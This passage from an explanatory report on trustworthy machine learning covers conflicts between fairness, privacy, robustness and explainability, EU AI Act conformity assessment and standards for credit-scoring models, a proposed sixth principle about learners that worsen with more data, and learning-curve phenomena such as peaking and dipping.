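His practical advice is still sound, because developers usually cannot predict which conflicts will affect their own model. He recommends ranking the principles before building anything, choosing metrics for each, and testing all of them after every change. A lender that switches to DP-SGD, for example, would measure the loss in accuracy, recalculate its approval gaps, and recheck its explanations. Running these tests takes much less work than dealing with damage discovered after thousands of refusals.

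### Conflicts as incompatible invariances

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer a common explanation for the conflicts. They describe each principle as a demand for *invariance*, meaning that a model's behaviour should stay the same when something specific changes:

- Fairness requires stability when someone's protected attribute changes.
- Privacy requires stability when one person's record enters or leaves the training data.
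- Robustness requires stability when the environment changes, for example when a hospital's model moves to another hospital.
- Explainability requires a model to ignore irrelevant changes and respond predictably to relevant ones.

Accuracy, by contrast, improves when a model uses any pattern that predicts the outcome. Suppose older patients return to hospital more often, partly because they are sicker and partly because their insurance gives them worse care. Using both patterns makes the model more accurate. Demographic parity requires the model to predict readmission equally often for old and young patients, so the model has to suppress the effects of both illness and insurance.

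Binkyte and colleagues propose *causal models* as the remedy. A causal model includes a graph whose arrows show what influences what. For example, age might influence readmission through both laboratory results and insurance. The developer can block the insurance path as unfair and keep the laboratory path as medically justified, so the model does not have to ignore everything related to age.

A test of the idea used 6,000 simulated patients in three hospitals. The causal model used only the laboratory result and the hospital. It scored better on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability than an ordinary model, a model trained on noisy data and a model with a fairness penalty. Another method did best in a hospital missing from its training data. It had no full causal graph, but it trained on varied hospitals and on records altered to change the patient's insurance.

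This is weak evidence for the remedy. The researchers generated the data from a causal graph and gave the causal model the same graph. They defined explainability as the share of the variation in predictions that came from the two approved features, so a model using only those features was certain to score 100%. The fairness and privacy scores both depended on how much the model used or revealed insurance type, so removing insurance type improved both. The causal model also received the hospital's identity directly, while the other models received only a noisy indicator of it, which may explain some of the causal model's advantage in accuracy. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call the simulation a proof of concept.

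A real lender would have to work out the causal graph, and usually could not do so from its records alone. Suppose people who have recently changed jobs default more often. Changing jobs might use up their savings and lead them to default, or an illness might cause both the job change and the default. The same records could fit either explanation. Experts, experiments or data from varied settings can help, but experts can be wrong, and a lender cannot make people change jobs to see what happens.

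A wrong causal graph can make an unfair model look justified. In the simulation, being in the older group raises the laboratory result by 0.8 on average, and each unit of that result adds 1.5 to a patient's underlying risk score. The approved path therefore adds an average of 1.2 to older patients' scores, six times the direct effect of age that the causal model removes. If the test read too high for older people, the model would keep this larger disparity, which would count as legitimate under the graph. The opposite mistake, treating a legitimate path as unfair, would discard useful medical information. Binkyte and colleagues discuss incorrect graphs but did not test one.

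Methods that don't require a full graph can also fail. If the same misleading pattern appears at every hospital in the training data, the model will treat it as reliable.

Causal knowledge still has practical value. Binkyte and colleagues cite work by Tople and colleagues in which causal models resisted membership inference better and needed less added noise to protect privacy. Drawing even a partial causal graph can require a lender to state which influences it considers acceptable. But people can agree that age affects illness and still disagree about whether a decision should depend on age.

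The invariance account also leaves out some conflicts. A fairness audit threatens privacy because the lender has to collect sensitive data, and disclosure threatens security because attackers can also read what is disclosed. Neither problem comes from how the model responds to a change, so a better causal model would not solve either one.

### Choosing between imperfect models

A developer can start by training several models and discarding each one that some other model matches or beats on every metric and beats on at least one. The remaining models form a *Pareto frontier*. Choosing between them means giving up something on one metric to gain on another.

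The table shows three neural networks from Rivas and Frank's income study. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on high earners and its accuracy on everyone else. The gap in predictions is the percentage of men predicted to have high incomes minus the percentage of women. The gap among high earners is the same difference, calculated only for people who actually have high incomes, so a negative figure means the model correctly predicts high incomes more often for women than for men.

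| Training | Balanced accuracy, unaltered data | Balanced accuracy, under attack | Gap in predictions, under attack | Gap among high earners, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.27% | 62.75% | 24.22 points | 6.42 points |
| Robust | 77.53% | 74.20% | 18.89 points | 9.87 points |
| Robust with a fairness limit | 74.32% | 71.09% | 9.59 points | −9.79 points |

The choice of metrics determines which models a developer considers. Both robust models beat the ordinary one on accuracy under attack and on the gap in predictions, so a developer who counts only those two metrics would rule out the ordinary model. It returns to the frontier if accuracy on unaltered data also counts, because it scores highest there. The figures in the last column are uncertain, since each varied by about 5 points across three training runs.

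Rivas and Frank tried several fairness limits, and each tighter limit reduced the gap in predictions by less for each further point of accuracy lost under attack. Starting from the robust model, a loose limit reduced the gap by 3.6 points for each point of accuracy lost. Tightening it to the limit in the table reduced the gap by 2.6 points for each further point lost, and the strictest limit by only 1.6. These figures can help a developer see when a further reduction would sacrifice more accuracy than an earlier one of the same size, but they don't determine how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap.

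Some developers combine the metrics into a single score, which makes the decision look more objective than it is, because someone still has to choose the weight. If one point of accuracy counts as much as two points of the gap, the limit in the table scores better than both the looser and the stricter one. If it counts as much as three, the looser limit scores best. The people who gain from a more accurate model may not be the ones who suffer from the larger gap.

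Cresswell suggests involving a model's developers, users and subjects in setting priorities before development begins. A lender would be sensible to set minimum standards then, such as the largest acceptable approval gap and the highest acceptable ε, and then choose the most accurate model that meets them. A lender that sets its standards after seeing the results can too easily pick ones that favour the cheapest or most profitable model. If no model meets the standards, the lender can look for a better method, collect more data or leave the decisions to its staff.

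The frontier includes only the models that someone has tried, so an apparent conflict may disappear with a better method. However, Demelius and colleagues point out that choosing settings by comparing models trained on private data can leak information, so a full privacy guarantee has to cover the search as well as the final model. A lender with a strict limit on ε can therefore compare fewer models, and may have to accept a larger approval gap than it could have achieved with a longer search.

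## Checking systems against the principles in law and standards

A lender that sets its own minimum standards can also lower them. Laws and technical standards make this harder by turning principles into duties that someone else can check. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, does this to some degree for all five principles. Its most detailed requirements apply to *high-risk* systems, which include models used to decide who gets a loan.

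### Where the five principles appear in the AI Act

The table uses the original text in AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) and the amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Principle | Main articles | What a lender must do | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 13, 86 | Make outputs interpretable for staff, and explain the main elements of a decision to an applicant it harms | How faithful an explanation must be |
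| Robustness | 15 | Reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and maintain it | What level is appropriate |
| Transparency | 11, 13, 26, 49 | Keep a technical file, write instructions for use, tell applicants about the system and register it | How much of the file the public can see |
| Fairness | 4a, 10 | Examine the data for bias and take steps to prevent and correct it | Which fairness metric to use and how large a gap to allow |
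| Privacy | 2, 4a, 15 | Follow data protection law and guard against attacks on confidentiality | How much a model may reveal about its training data |

No article of the Act fully covers any of the five principles. Privacy depends mostly on data protection law, which the Act leaves in force. The European Commission's *Article 15* page mentions adversarial examples, poisoned training data and attacks on confidentiality, but the article sets no minimum size for the input changes a model must withstand and no limit on the privacy loss training may cause.

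The Omnibus addresses the conflict between fairness checks and privacy. EU law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, but the new Article 4a lets a lender use it to test for bias when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The lender must secure the records, keep them from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties could stop an outside auditor from checking the lender's figures against the original records.

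### The loan model's conformity assessment

If the lender builds its own model and offers loans in the EU, it is both the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it, under the Act. As the provider, it must carry out a *conformity assessment*, the legal procedure for showing that a product meets its requirements. This assessment is different from the proposed sixth principle of conformity.

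The lender first has to classify its system. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains that the high-risk list covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those used to detect fraud. The law firm William Fry notes that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a credit-scoring system remains high-risk whatever other functions it has. The loan model is therefore high-risk, though this entry would not cover a model that scored only companies.

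Next, the lender compiles a technical file. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the required contents, which include the system's purpose and design, its accuracy for particular groups, and the metrics the lender used to test for discrimination. The lender must also explain why its metrics are appropriate, how it obtained and selected its data, and any trade-offs it made, such as giving up accuracy to narrow an approval gap. The people responsible for the tests must date and sign the test reports.

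Annex IV does not set a maximum error rate or a maximum gap in approval rates between groups. A lender whose model was wrong about 30% of loans could complete every part of the file. It would still have to argue that this accuracy was appropriate under Article 15, but the lender would be the first to assess that argument.

The European Commission's *Article 43* page confirms that providers of credit-scoring systems use *internal control*, which involves no outside body. Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024) lists three checks:

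1. The lender verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines the technical file to assess whether the model complies.
3. It verifies that its development process and its plans for monitoring the model match the file.

Providers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, need an outside assessment by a *notified body*, an organisation that national authorities have approved for this work, unless they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications. The Commission can extend outside assessment to credit scoring and other areas if it finds that internal control is not working well enough and there are enough notified bodies.

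If the lender concludes that its model complies, it signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark found on many products sold in the EU, and registers the system in an EU database. As the deployer, it must also assess how the model could affect people's fundamental rights before using it. Once the model is in use, the lender must monitor its performance.

A *substantial modification* requires a new conformity assessment, which could be a serious burden for a lender that retrains its model every month. However, the Act exempts changes to a system that continues to learn if the provider planned them and documented them in the original file. The provider must also explain in that file how the system will keep complying after the changes.

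It can be hard to tell whether a changed system is still the one that was assessed. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, describes a hospital triage model whose provider responds to a disease outbreak. The provider retrains the model every night for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces counterfactual explanations. It insists that the system is the same because its accuracy has stayed stable, but many clinicians think it needs a new assessment. Ferrario suggests treating a system as the same only if it has the same function, has the same requirements for working properly and meets them to the same degree, allowing for changes agreed in advance.

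This test would detect some changes that a comparison of accuracy would miss, such as the new explanations. But it could also classify an unchanged loan model as a different system if a recession raised its error rate from 8% to 13%. That rise is a matter for monitoring, and the lender may need to correct or withdraw the model whether or not it considers the model the same system. Ferrario recommends that providers state a system's purpose in testable terms and report its performance in a standard format, which would help with both problems.

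### Delayed duties and unfinished standards

The lender does not have to complete this procedure yet. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start of the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses on the high-risk list. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the requirements start on 2 August 2028.

The high-risk requirements will apply to models already in use before the new date, 2 December 2027, only if their design later changes significantly. The amendment does not specify whether retraining the lender's model on new data would count as such a change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

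EU lawmakers gave late standards as one reason for the delay, along with missing guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities. A *harmonised standard* is a technical standard that the Commission has requested and accepted as a way to meet a law. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers (a *presumption of conformity*). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a second one in August 2025.

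In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up their work on standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft can skip the final vote if it gets enough support in an earlier consultation. Comments from that consultation are then left for the next version, so a valid objection may not change the first one. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards are developed.

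EN 18286, on quality management, is so far the only standard with harmonised status for high-risk AI. It gained that status on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The standard supports Article 17, which requires a provider to have documented procedures for matters such as design, testing and data management. A lender that follows it can therefore get a presumption that its procedures comply, but not that its model is accurate, robust or fair.

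Other standards are still in draft. In May 2026 the standards bodies put several out for consultation, including CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). They expect to publish a cybersecurity standard in January 2027 and one on logging, or keeping records of what a system does, in May 2027. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission must still review each published standard before that standard can give a presumption of conformity.

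### Voluntary checks

A lender can also use voluntary checks, which differ in what they examine. NIST's framework has four functions, in which the lender assigns responsibility for risks (*govern*), describes how it will use the model and whom it could harm (*map*), tests the model (*measure*), and decides what to do about the results (*manage*). A lender that follows the framework examines the model's behaviour, but it chooses its own tests and thresholds, and NIST does not certify the result.

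ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI. An outside body can audit a lender, for example, and certify that it meets the requirements. The certificate covers the management system and does not show that any particular loan model has an acceptable error rate.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, also focuses on organisations. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies must choose auditors before knowing exactly what the standards will require.

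Some certification schemes do test the product. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, describe one that the certification company TÜV Austria has developed since 2019 with university researchers. It has three core requirements:

- a precise statistical definition of where the system will be used
- minimum performance levels based on the risks
- a statistical test on independent samples from that setting.

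Suppose an auditor requires evidence that the loan model's error rate is below 10%. If the model makes 80 errors on 1,000 new loans, its measured rate is 8%, and the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 9.5%, so the model passes. If it makes 16 errors on 200 loans, the measured rate is still 8%, but the upper limit rises to nearly 12%, so the auditor would need more data. The sample must also represent all applicants, so the lender might have to approve some randomly chosen applicants whom the model would refuse, to see whether they repay.

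| Check | Main subject | Who checks | Who sets performance thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU internal control | The provider's process and its documents about one product | The provider | The provider, subject to the law |
| NIST framework | An organisation's process for managing risks | The organisation | The organisation |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | An organisation's management system | An outside certifier | The organisation |
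| White House accord | A company's internal controls | Outside auditors | Not yet settled |
| TÜV Austria scheme | A product's behaviour, and how its developers built it | An outside auditor | The scheme, according to risk |

TÜV Austria's auditors have used their scheme on several systems already in operation. Schweighofer and colleagues report that common problems included a poorly defined intended setting, neglect of bias and no way to detect distribution shift. Some systems had *data leakage*, meaning that information from the test data had reached the model during development. A purely organisational audit could easily miss this, because a lender can follow its testing procedure exactly and still have copies of test loans in its training data.

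These findings are useful evidence about what auditors can catch, but they come from people who developed the scheme, several of whom work for the company that offers it. They also do not show whether certified systems cause less harm than uncertified ones. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar systems with and without certification and follow the systems' decisions over time.

### Do the checks become paperwork?

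Critics worry that a provider can pass a check by documenting a test, whatever the result. For example, the checklist in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* includes yes-or-no questions about whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy and error rates, and whether it has completed and recorded robustness tests. A lender could answer yes to both even if its model had failed the robustness tests.

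Vague requirements also make it easy to count almost any good practice as compliance. AAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* points out that the Act does not clearly define these terms. The institute's own guide links Article 15 to *containerisation*, packaging software so that it runs the same way on different computers. This can prevent some technical faults, but it does not correct a loan model that makes bad decisions.

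Standards makers reply that a documented process is easier to check than a general principle. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) argues that harmonised standards give companies legal certainty and turn regulation into usable engineering practice. The consumer organisation ANEC, which helped draft EN 18286, says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that the standard translates legal requirements into processes that others can verify.

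This is partly true. Signed test reports make it harder for a lender to deny what it knew, and a regulator can compare them with the model's actual performance. Under the Omnibus, a national equality body can also obtain the lender's documentation through the authority that supervises AI products. Some forthcoming standards may also go beyond process. CEN-CENELEC's draft *prEN 18282* (2026) is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a cybersecurity measure achieves its goal.

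But a verifiable process is not enough if nobody has decided what result is acceptable. Although no single threshold would suit every industry, regulators could set thresholds for particular uses, as TÜV Austria's scheme does, and specify the metric, the population and the required confidence. For credit scoring, they could start by setting a maximum rate of wrongful refusals for each group and requiring lenders to collect the data needed to estimate that rate.

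Even with a threshold for finished models, the lender that retrains every month could either test all twelve models a year or look for evidence that its learner will keep producing models that meet the threshold. The Act's exemption for planned changes points towards the second option, because it requires the lender to explain how the system will stay compliant. But EN 18286, the only harmonised standard so far, covers the lender's quality management rather than the learner's behaviour.

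## The proposal to add conformity as a sixth principle

The case for adding conformity to the five principles is that the learner, the algorithm that produces models, needs checking separately from the models themselves. A lender that retrains its loan model every month plans to use models that do not exist yet, so it relies on its learner as well as on each finished model. People expect certain things of a learner, such as that more data will improve its models, and conformity would require showing that the learner meets those expectations.

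"Conformity" is not an established name for this property. The IBM, European Commission, OECD and NIST lists don't include it, and researchers who study the problem use other terms. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) calls learners "badly behaved" if more data can make them worse. *On Safety in Machine Learning* (Viering, 2023) treats the same problem as one of safety, and *Counterintuitive Behavior of Clustering Quality* (Loog and Bicego, 2025) uses the term "counterintuitive behavior." The argument for a sixth principle has no standard version either, so the one below is reconstructed from this research.

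A similar idea already exists for finished systems. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) describes three conditions that Winikoff set for trusting an autonomous system: people can seek redress, the system can explain decisions that harm its user, and testing or proof gives assurance that its key behavioural properties hold. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), practitioners in fields such as defence and insurance also defined trustworthiness largely as consistent, unsurprising behaviour. One who worked on telecoms infrastructure wanted a system to deliver "nothing more, nothing less" than what people expect.

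### Expectations about models and learners

An expectation about a model is about one fixed function. For example, a lender might expect that a higher income, with everything else unchanged, never lowers an applicant's score. The lender can test this by raising the incomes in a few thousand applications and rerunning the model.

An expectation about a learner concerns what happens when the training data change, so testing it takes at least two models. Loog and Viering consider it reasonable to require that a learner improve with more data on average. A single new batch of records can always be misleading by chance. If A(Sₙ) is the model that learner A returns from a training set Sₙ of n examples, its expected risk is

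R̄ₙ = E[R(A(Sₙ))]

where R is the model's risk and E averages over all the training sets of that size that the lender might have collected. A learner meets the expectation if

R̄ₙ₊₁ ≤ R̄ₙ for every n

A February model that makes more mistakes than January's is therefore not enough to show that the learner violates the expectation.

The expectation about income can also apply to the learner, which must then return only models whose scores never fall as income rises. Testing January's model does not show that February's will meet the expectation, but with such a learner the lender does not need to repeat the test.

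Researchers seem to expect more data to help. Loog and Viering cite several publications that state or assume this, and the summary review of one of their earlier papers called the idea "folk wisdom".

### The argument for a sixth principle

The argument has five steps:

1. An organisation that retrains a model relies on its learner, because it plans to use the next model before that model exists.
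2. This reliance rests on expectations, such as that extra records will not make decisions worse on average.
3. Learners can violate these expectations even when the code has no bugs and the data are accurate.
4. Checking each finished model against the five principles can miss the violation.
5. Relying on the learner is therefore justified only if there is separate evidence that it meets the expectations.

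Many practitioners doubt the third step and, in Loog and Viering's experience, dismiss the problem as one that occurs only in artificial examples. Loog and Viering reply that nobody has shown this. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, has since recorded clear violations on 61.1% of 72 datasets for one type of learner, but on 4.2% for a closely related type.

To illustrate the fourth step, suppose the lender first trains the loan model on 9,000 records and later on 18,000. The new records come from the same population as the old ones, so there is no distribution shift. The error rates in the table are averages over many possible training sets, so an unlucky training set does not explain the difference between them.

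| Check | Trained on 9,000 records | Trained on 18,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | A short list of rules gives the exact reason for each refusal | Same |
| Robustness | No income change of £2,000 or less turns an approval into a refusal | Same |
| Transparency | The model card gives the correct error rate | Same |
| Fairness | Approval rates for creditworthy men and women differ by 1 point | Same |
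| Privacy | ε is at most 1 for each borrower | Same |
| Average error rate | 8% | 9% |

Both models pass all five checks, but the one trained on twice as much data makes ten more wrong decisions per 1,000 applicants. Part of the problem is that the five principles omit accuracy, but adding a maximum error rate of 10% would not help because both models would meet it. The lender might not notice the change. If it tested each model on a separate set of 1,000 loans, the measured difference would have a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 6,000 loans for each model.

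A practical objection to the fifth step is that the lender could compare every new model with the old one and keep whichever does better, without knowing anything general about its learner. This is sensible when test data are plentiful and results arrive quickly. But loans can take years to repay, so the lender may have to choose a model long before it can measure the difference. This rule for choosing between models also becomes part of the learner, because it helps determine which model the lender uses. The lender would then want to know how often the rule picks the worse model.

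### Do robustness and reliability already cover it?

Some definitions of the existing principles are broad enough to include conformity. Baker and Xiang cite a definition of technical robustness that includes performing as expected. *Are You Worthy of My Trust?* (2023) lists "predictable" under robustness and reliability. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Li et al., 2026) groups validity, reliability, robustness and truthfulness together. Viering connects his idea of safety with the robustness of learning algorithms.

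Other definitions are too narrow. Wing defines robustness as how sensitive a system's outcome is to a change in its input, but a larger training set is not an input to the finished model. IBM's *A framework to render AI principles actionable* calls its pillar "adversarial robustness", which suggests attacks rather than retraining. NIST's "valid and reliable" is broader, but if a loan model is required to have an error rate below 10%, both models are valid.

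Generalisation is closer to conformity. *Trustworthy AI: From Principles to Practices* (2021) lists it among eight aspects of trustworthy AI, along with reproducibility. A model generalises well if it performs well on data it was not trained on. Both loan models generalise well, with error rates of 8% and 9%, but generalisation does not require the model trained on more data to have the lower error rate. Reproducibility would let an outsider repeat the training and get the same results, including the rise in errors.

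Researchers have also begun to apply the concept of robustness to more than changes in a model's inputs. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) examines how much performance varies because of randomness in a model's implementation, and warns that models with higher average accuracy can still vary widely. This work treats unpredictable variation as a lack of robustness, even when the inputs are unaltered. Extending the concept to include the effect of more data would be a fairly small step.

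The privacy principle already limits how much an extra record can worsen a learner's performance, through the guarantee of differential privacy. The simple loss lies between 0 and 1, so if δ is zero, adding one record can multiply the expected risk by at most e^ε. With an ε of 0.1, an 8% risk could rise to at most 8.8%. But ten extra records could raise it to as much as 22%, and the guarantee doesn't require the risk to fall.

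Conformity would fit under a broad definition of reliability, so the objection is a good reason not to add a sixth principle. It is a weaker reason not to require the assurance, because a lender can satisfy the usual tests for robustness and reliability without ever varying the amount of training data. A framework would have to require that test explicitly.

### When the expectation is wrong

People can also be wrong about what a good learner should do. Loog and Viering give an example from Grünwald and Kotłowski, in which a learner estimates the chance that a coin will land heads. It starts by treating every possible chance as equally likely, so it predicts heads with a probability of 1/2. The coin is fair, so this prediction is already the best possible.

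After one flip, the learner predicts the same result again with a probability of 2/3. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. The average penalty was 0.693 before the first flip, and afterwards it is

½ × (−ln ⅔) + ½ × (−ln ⅓) ≈ 0.752

For the fair coin, the average penalty rises again to 0.765 after two flips before falling back towards 0.693. More data has made the learner worse, but this is not an error, because the learner has no information that the coin is fair and one flip is real evidence about most coins. The average penalty over coins of every possible bias, all equally common, falls from 0.693 to about 0.637 after one flip. The learner therefore violates the expectation for one coin but meets it on average over all of them. An engineer who made it ignore the first flip to satisfy the stricter expectation would make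 it worse for most coins.

Expectations about a model can be wrong too. A loan officer might expect that lower debt never reduces an applicant's score, but some debt can be evidence of a good repayment record. Forcing the model to meet the expectation could make it less accurate.

Defenders of the principle can reply that it should apply only to expectations that someone has stated and examined. If the lender writes down that "more data should help", it has to decide whether it means in every market or on average across markets, and it may discover that the stricter version is unreasonable. The expectation is also achievable in some cases. *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (2025) proves that a standard method of fitting linear models always improves with more data under one measure of loss, if the inputs and errors follow bell curves.

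Even a reasonable expectation can be too weak to be useful on its own. Loog and Viering mention a learner called Memorize, which looks up each case in its training data and returns the answer recorded most often for it. It provably never gets worse with more data, but it learns nothing about new cases. A lender using it could make sensible decisions only about applicants whose details exactly matched an old record. A conformity requirement would therefore need to be paired with a minimum standard of accuracy.

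### Whose expectations should count?

A lender, its applicants and a regulator may expect different things from retraining. Suppose 90% of applicants belong to group A and 10% to group B, and the model is wrong about 8% of each. After retraining on more data, the error rate falls to 7% in group A but rises to 12% in group B. The overall rate falls to 7.5%, which meets the lender's expectation of fewer errors, but applicants in group B could reasonably complain that they expected the model to become no less accurate for them.

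*On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) observes that developers often specify machine learning applications by measures of optimisation and efficiency, not by requirements that reflect stakeholders' needs. It also shows how hard it is to turn an ordinary expectation into a specification. For example, the UK Highway Code tells drivers who have overtaken to move back to the left as soon as they can without cutting in. Learner drivers spend much of their training on what such rules mean in particular situations, and a self-driving car would need them stated much more exactly.

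Two people can also agree on an expectation and mean different things by it. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that learn from people's choices between two answers. Training on a choice of answer A over answer B can make A less likely, though most people would expect the opposite. For example, if training lowers A's score from 2.0 to 1.8 and B's from 1.5 to 1.0, A's score falls but its lead over B grows from 0.5 to 0.8. Bareilles and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, adding such a choice with a very small weight never reduces A's lead, even though A's own score may fall. Whether the model behaved as expected therefore depends on whether the person was thinking of A's score or its lead. They warn that people who cannot predict the effect of their choices may have an incentive to misreport what they prefer.

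AlgorithmWatch's *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework* similarly criticizes the EU guidelines as vague about who is supposed to trust whom or what. It also raises the question of what makes an AI system the same system over time. To address both issues, a conformity requirement would have to specify whose expectations it protects and whether it covers the learner, the current model or both.

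Fairness also requires someone to decide which metric matters and to whom, so the need to choose is not an objection specific to conformity. But "people expect" sounds like a fact about everyone, and it can hide a choice that the developer made alone. For a loan model, the regulator could reasonably require that more data not raise the average rate of wrongful refusals in any group. That would protect group B even when the lender's overall error rate falls.

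### Is "conformity" a good name?

The word "conformity" already has other meanings in this field, as in the EU AI Act's conformity assessment. Conformal prediction attaches a set of possible answers to each prediction and controls how often the set misses the right one. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) connects this method with trustworthiness. Neither the assessment nor the method guarantees that a learner improves with more data. If a lender advertised its EU declaration of conformity, customers could easily take it as evidence about future versions of its model.

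"Learner reliability" would be a clearer name than "conformity" and would also fit under an existing heading. A defender could keep "conformity" and define it carefully, as with many technical terms, but there is little reason to accept the confusion when changing the label would inconvenience so few people.

### Other candidates for a sixth principle

*Uncertainty quantification*, which Cresswell includes among his principles, would limit the damage from a worse loan model by letting staff review the cases in which it was uncertain. If the uncertainty estimates of the model trained on 18,000 records reflected its weakness, it might refer 15% of applicants to staff instead of 10%. But those estimates could be perfectly accurate while the learner continued to get worse.

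*Predictability* seems closest to conformity. Researchers in Predictable AI want people to be able to anticipate properties such as a system's accuracy and safety before they use it. But a predictable learner can still violate the expectation that more data helps. For example, the lender might be able to forecast that doubling its data would raise the error rate from 8% to 9%. A learner might also always improve, but by amounts that nobody could forecast. Predictability may be the more useful property for a lender deciding whether to pay for more records, because the lender needs to know the size of the improvement as well as the direction.

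*Safety* has a wider scope. Kennedy-Mayo and Gord describe it as the expectation that a model will not endanger people under expected operating conditions. A medical model could improve with every new record and still be too dangerous to use, and a film recommender could get slightly worse without endangering anyone. For high-stakes systems, limiting harm therefore matters more than ensuring steady improvement.

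*Accountability* is the strongest candidate for a sixth principle. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes it as covering the regulatory requirements that bind the other principles together, including assigning responsibility when a system fails. Accountability would require someone at the lender to justify the retraining and answer to the applicants it harmed, though it would not stop the error rate from rising. It also applies to every system that affects people, whereas assurance about a learner matters mainly when an organisation plans to retrain. A framework could therefore require that assurance as a test of reliability in those cases.

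## When training does not do what people expect

The case for checking a learner separately from its models depends on the claim that a learner can produce worse models when given more data, even if the learner has no bugs and the data is accurate. Researchers have proved this for several standard learners and found it on real datasets, though much more often with some learners than with others. Language models raise a further problem because training can change their behavior as well as their error rate.

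### Learning curves and monotone learners

A *learning curve* plots a learner's expected risk R̄ₙ against n, the number of training examples. The learner is *monotone* if its curve never rises, which matches the expectation that more data should help on average.

The curve shows an average, so one model that gets worse with more data does not prove that the learner is not monotone. Suppose models trained on 9,000 loan records have an average error rate of 8%, and the lender adds 1,000 records. Three times out of four, the new model's error rate is 7.5%. One time in four, the extra records happen to include too many unusual borrowers, and the error rate is 8.9%. The average falls to 7.85%, even though a quarter of lenders who did this would have an error rate above 8%. To show that a learner is not monotone, a researcher has to calculate the average exactly for a known population or train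 the learner many times on different samples.

*Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* (Loog, Viering and Mey, 2019) defines stricter and looser versions of the rule. The strictest requires that the curve not rise at any n, whatever population the data come from. A looser one requires this only beyond some number of examples N, again for every population. The looser version is more relevant to a lender with 9,000 records, which may never encounter problems that affect only small training sets.

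### Peaking

In *peaking*, the curve falls, rises to a peak and then falls again. The peak usually comes where the number of training examples is close to the number of features. Researchers first observed peaking in 1989, in a linear classifier. The same pattern in neural networks is now better known as *double descent*.

Suppose an outcome depends on 100 independent features, each following a bell curve, plus random noise with a variance of 1. The learner picks the weights that best fit its training data. If many sets of weights fit perfectly, it picks the smallest. If the squares of the true weights add up to 10, standard formulas give these average squared errors, not counting the noise that no model could predict:

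| Training examples | Average excess error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 |
| 70 | 5.4 |
| 90 | 11.0 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

With 90 or 110 examples, the learner does worse than it would with no data and a weight of zero on every feature. With 70 examples, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and the learner can use small ones. With 100, only one set fits perfectly. That set has to reproduce all the noise, which usually takes very large weights that cancel out on the training examples but not on new ones. With 1,000 examples, no set of weights can reproduce the noise, so most of it averages out.

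Peaking can occur even with the right kind of model. In this example, the learner fits a weighted sum of the features, and the outcome really is one. A penalty on large weights can remove the peak, but Loog and Viering warn that developers have to tune it carefully. A lender with a dozen features and 9,000 records is far past the peak, but adding the counts of 9,000 different words from applicants' letters to a linear model could put the lender at the peak.

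### Dipping

In *dipping*, the error curve may fall at first, but it eventually rises and never returns to its lowest point, even with infinitely many examples. The best expected performance therefore comes from a limited amount of data.

For example, suppose half of all applicants would repay. Of these, 90% have no debts, and the other 10% are wealthy people who owe £200,000 on other properties. Everyone who would default owes £10,000. A simple learner called *nearest centroid* calculates each group's average debt in its training data, then assigns each new applicant to the group with the closer average.

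When the learner is trained on one repayer and one defaulter, the repayer usually has no debts. The learner then refuses anyone who owes more than £5,000, which is wrong only for the wealthy repayers. With unlimited data, it learns that repayers owe £20,000 on average, so it approves people who owe more than £15,000 and refuses everyone who owes less, including the 90% of repayers who owe nothing. Its expected error rate rises from 9% with one example of each group to 31% with ten, and approaches 45% as the data grow.

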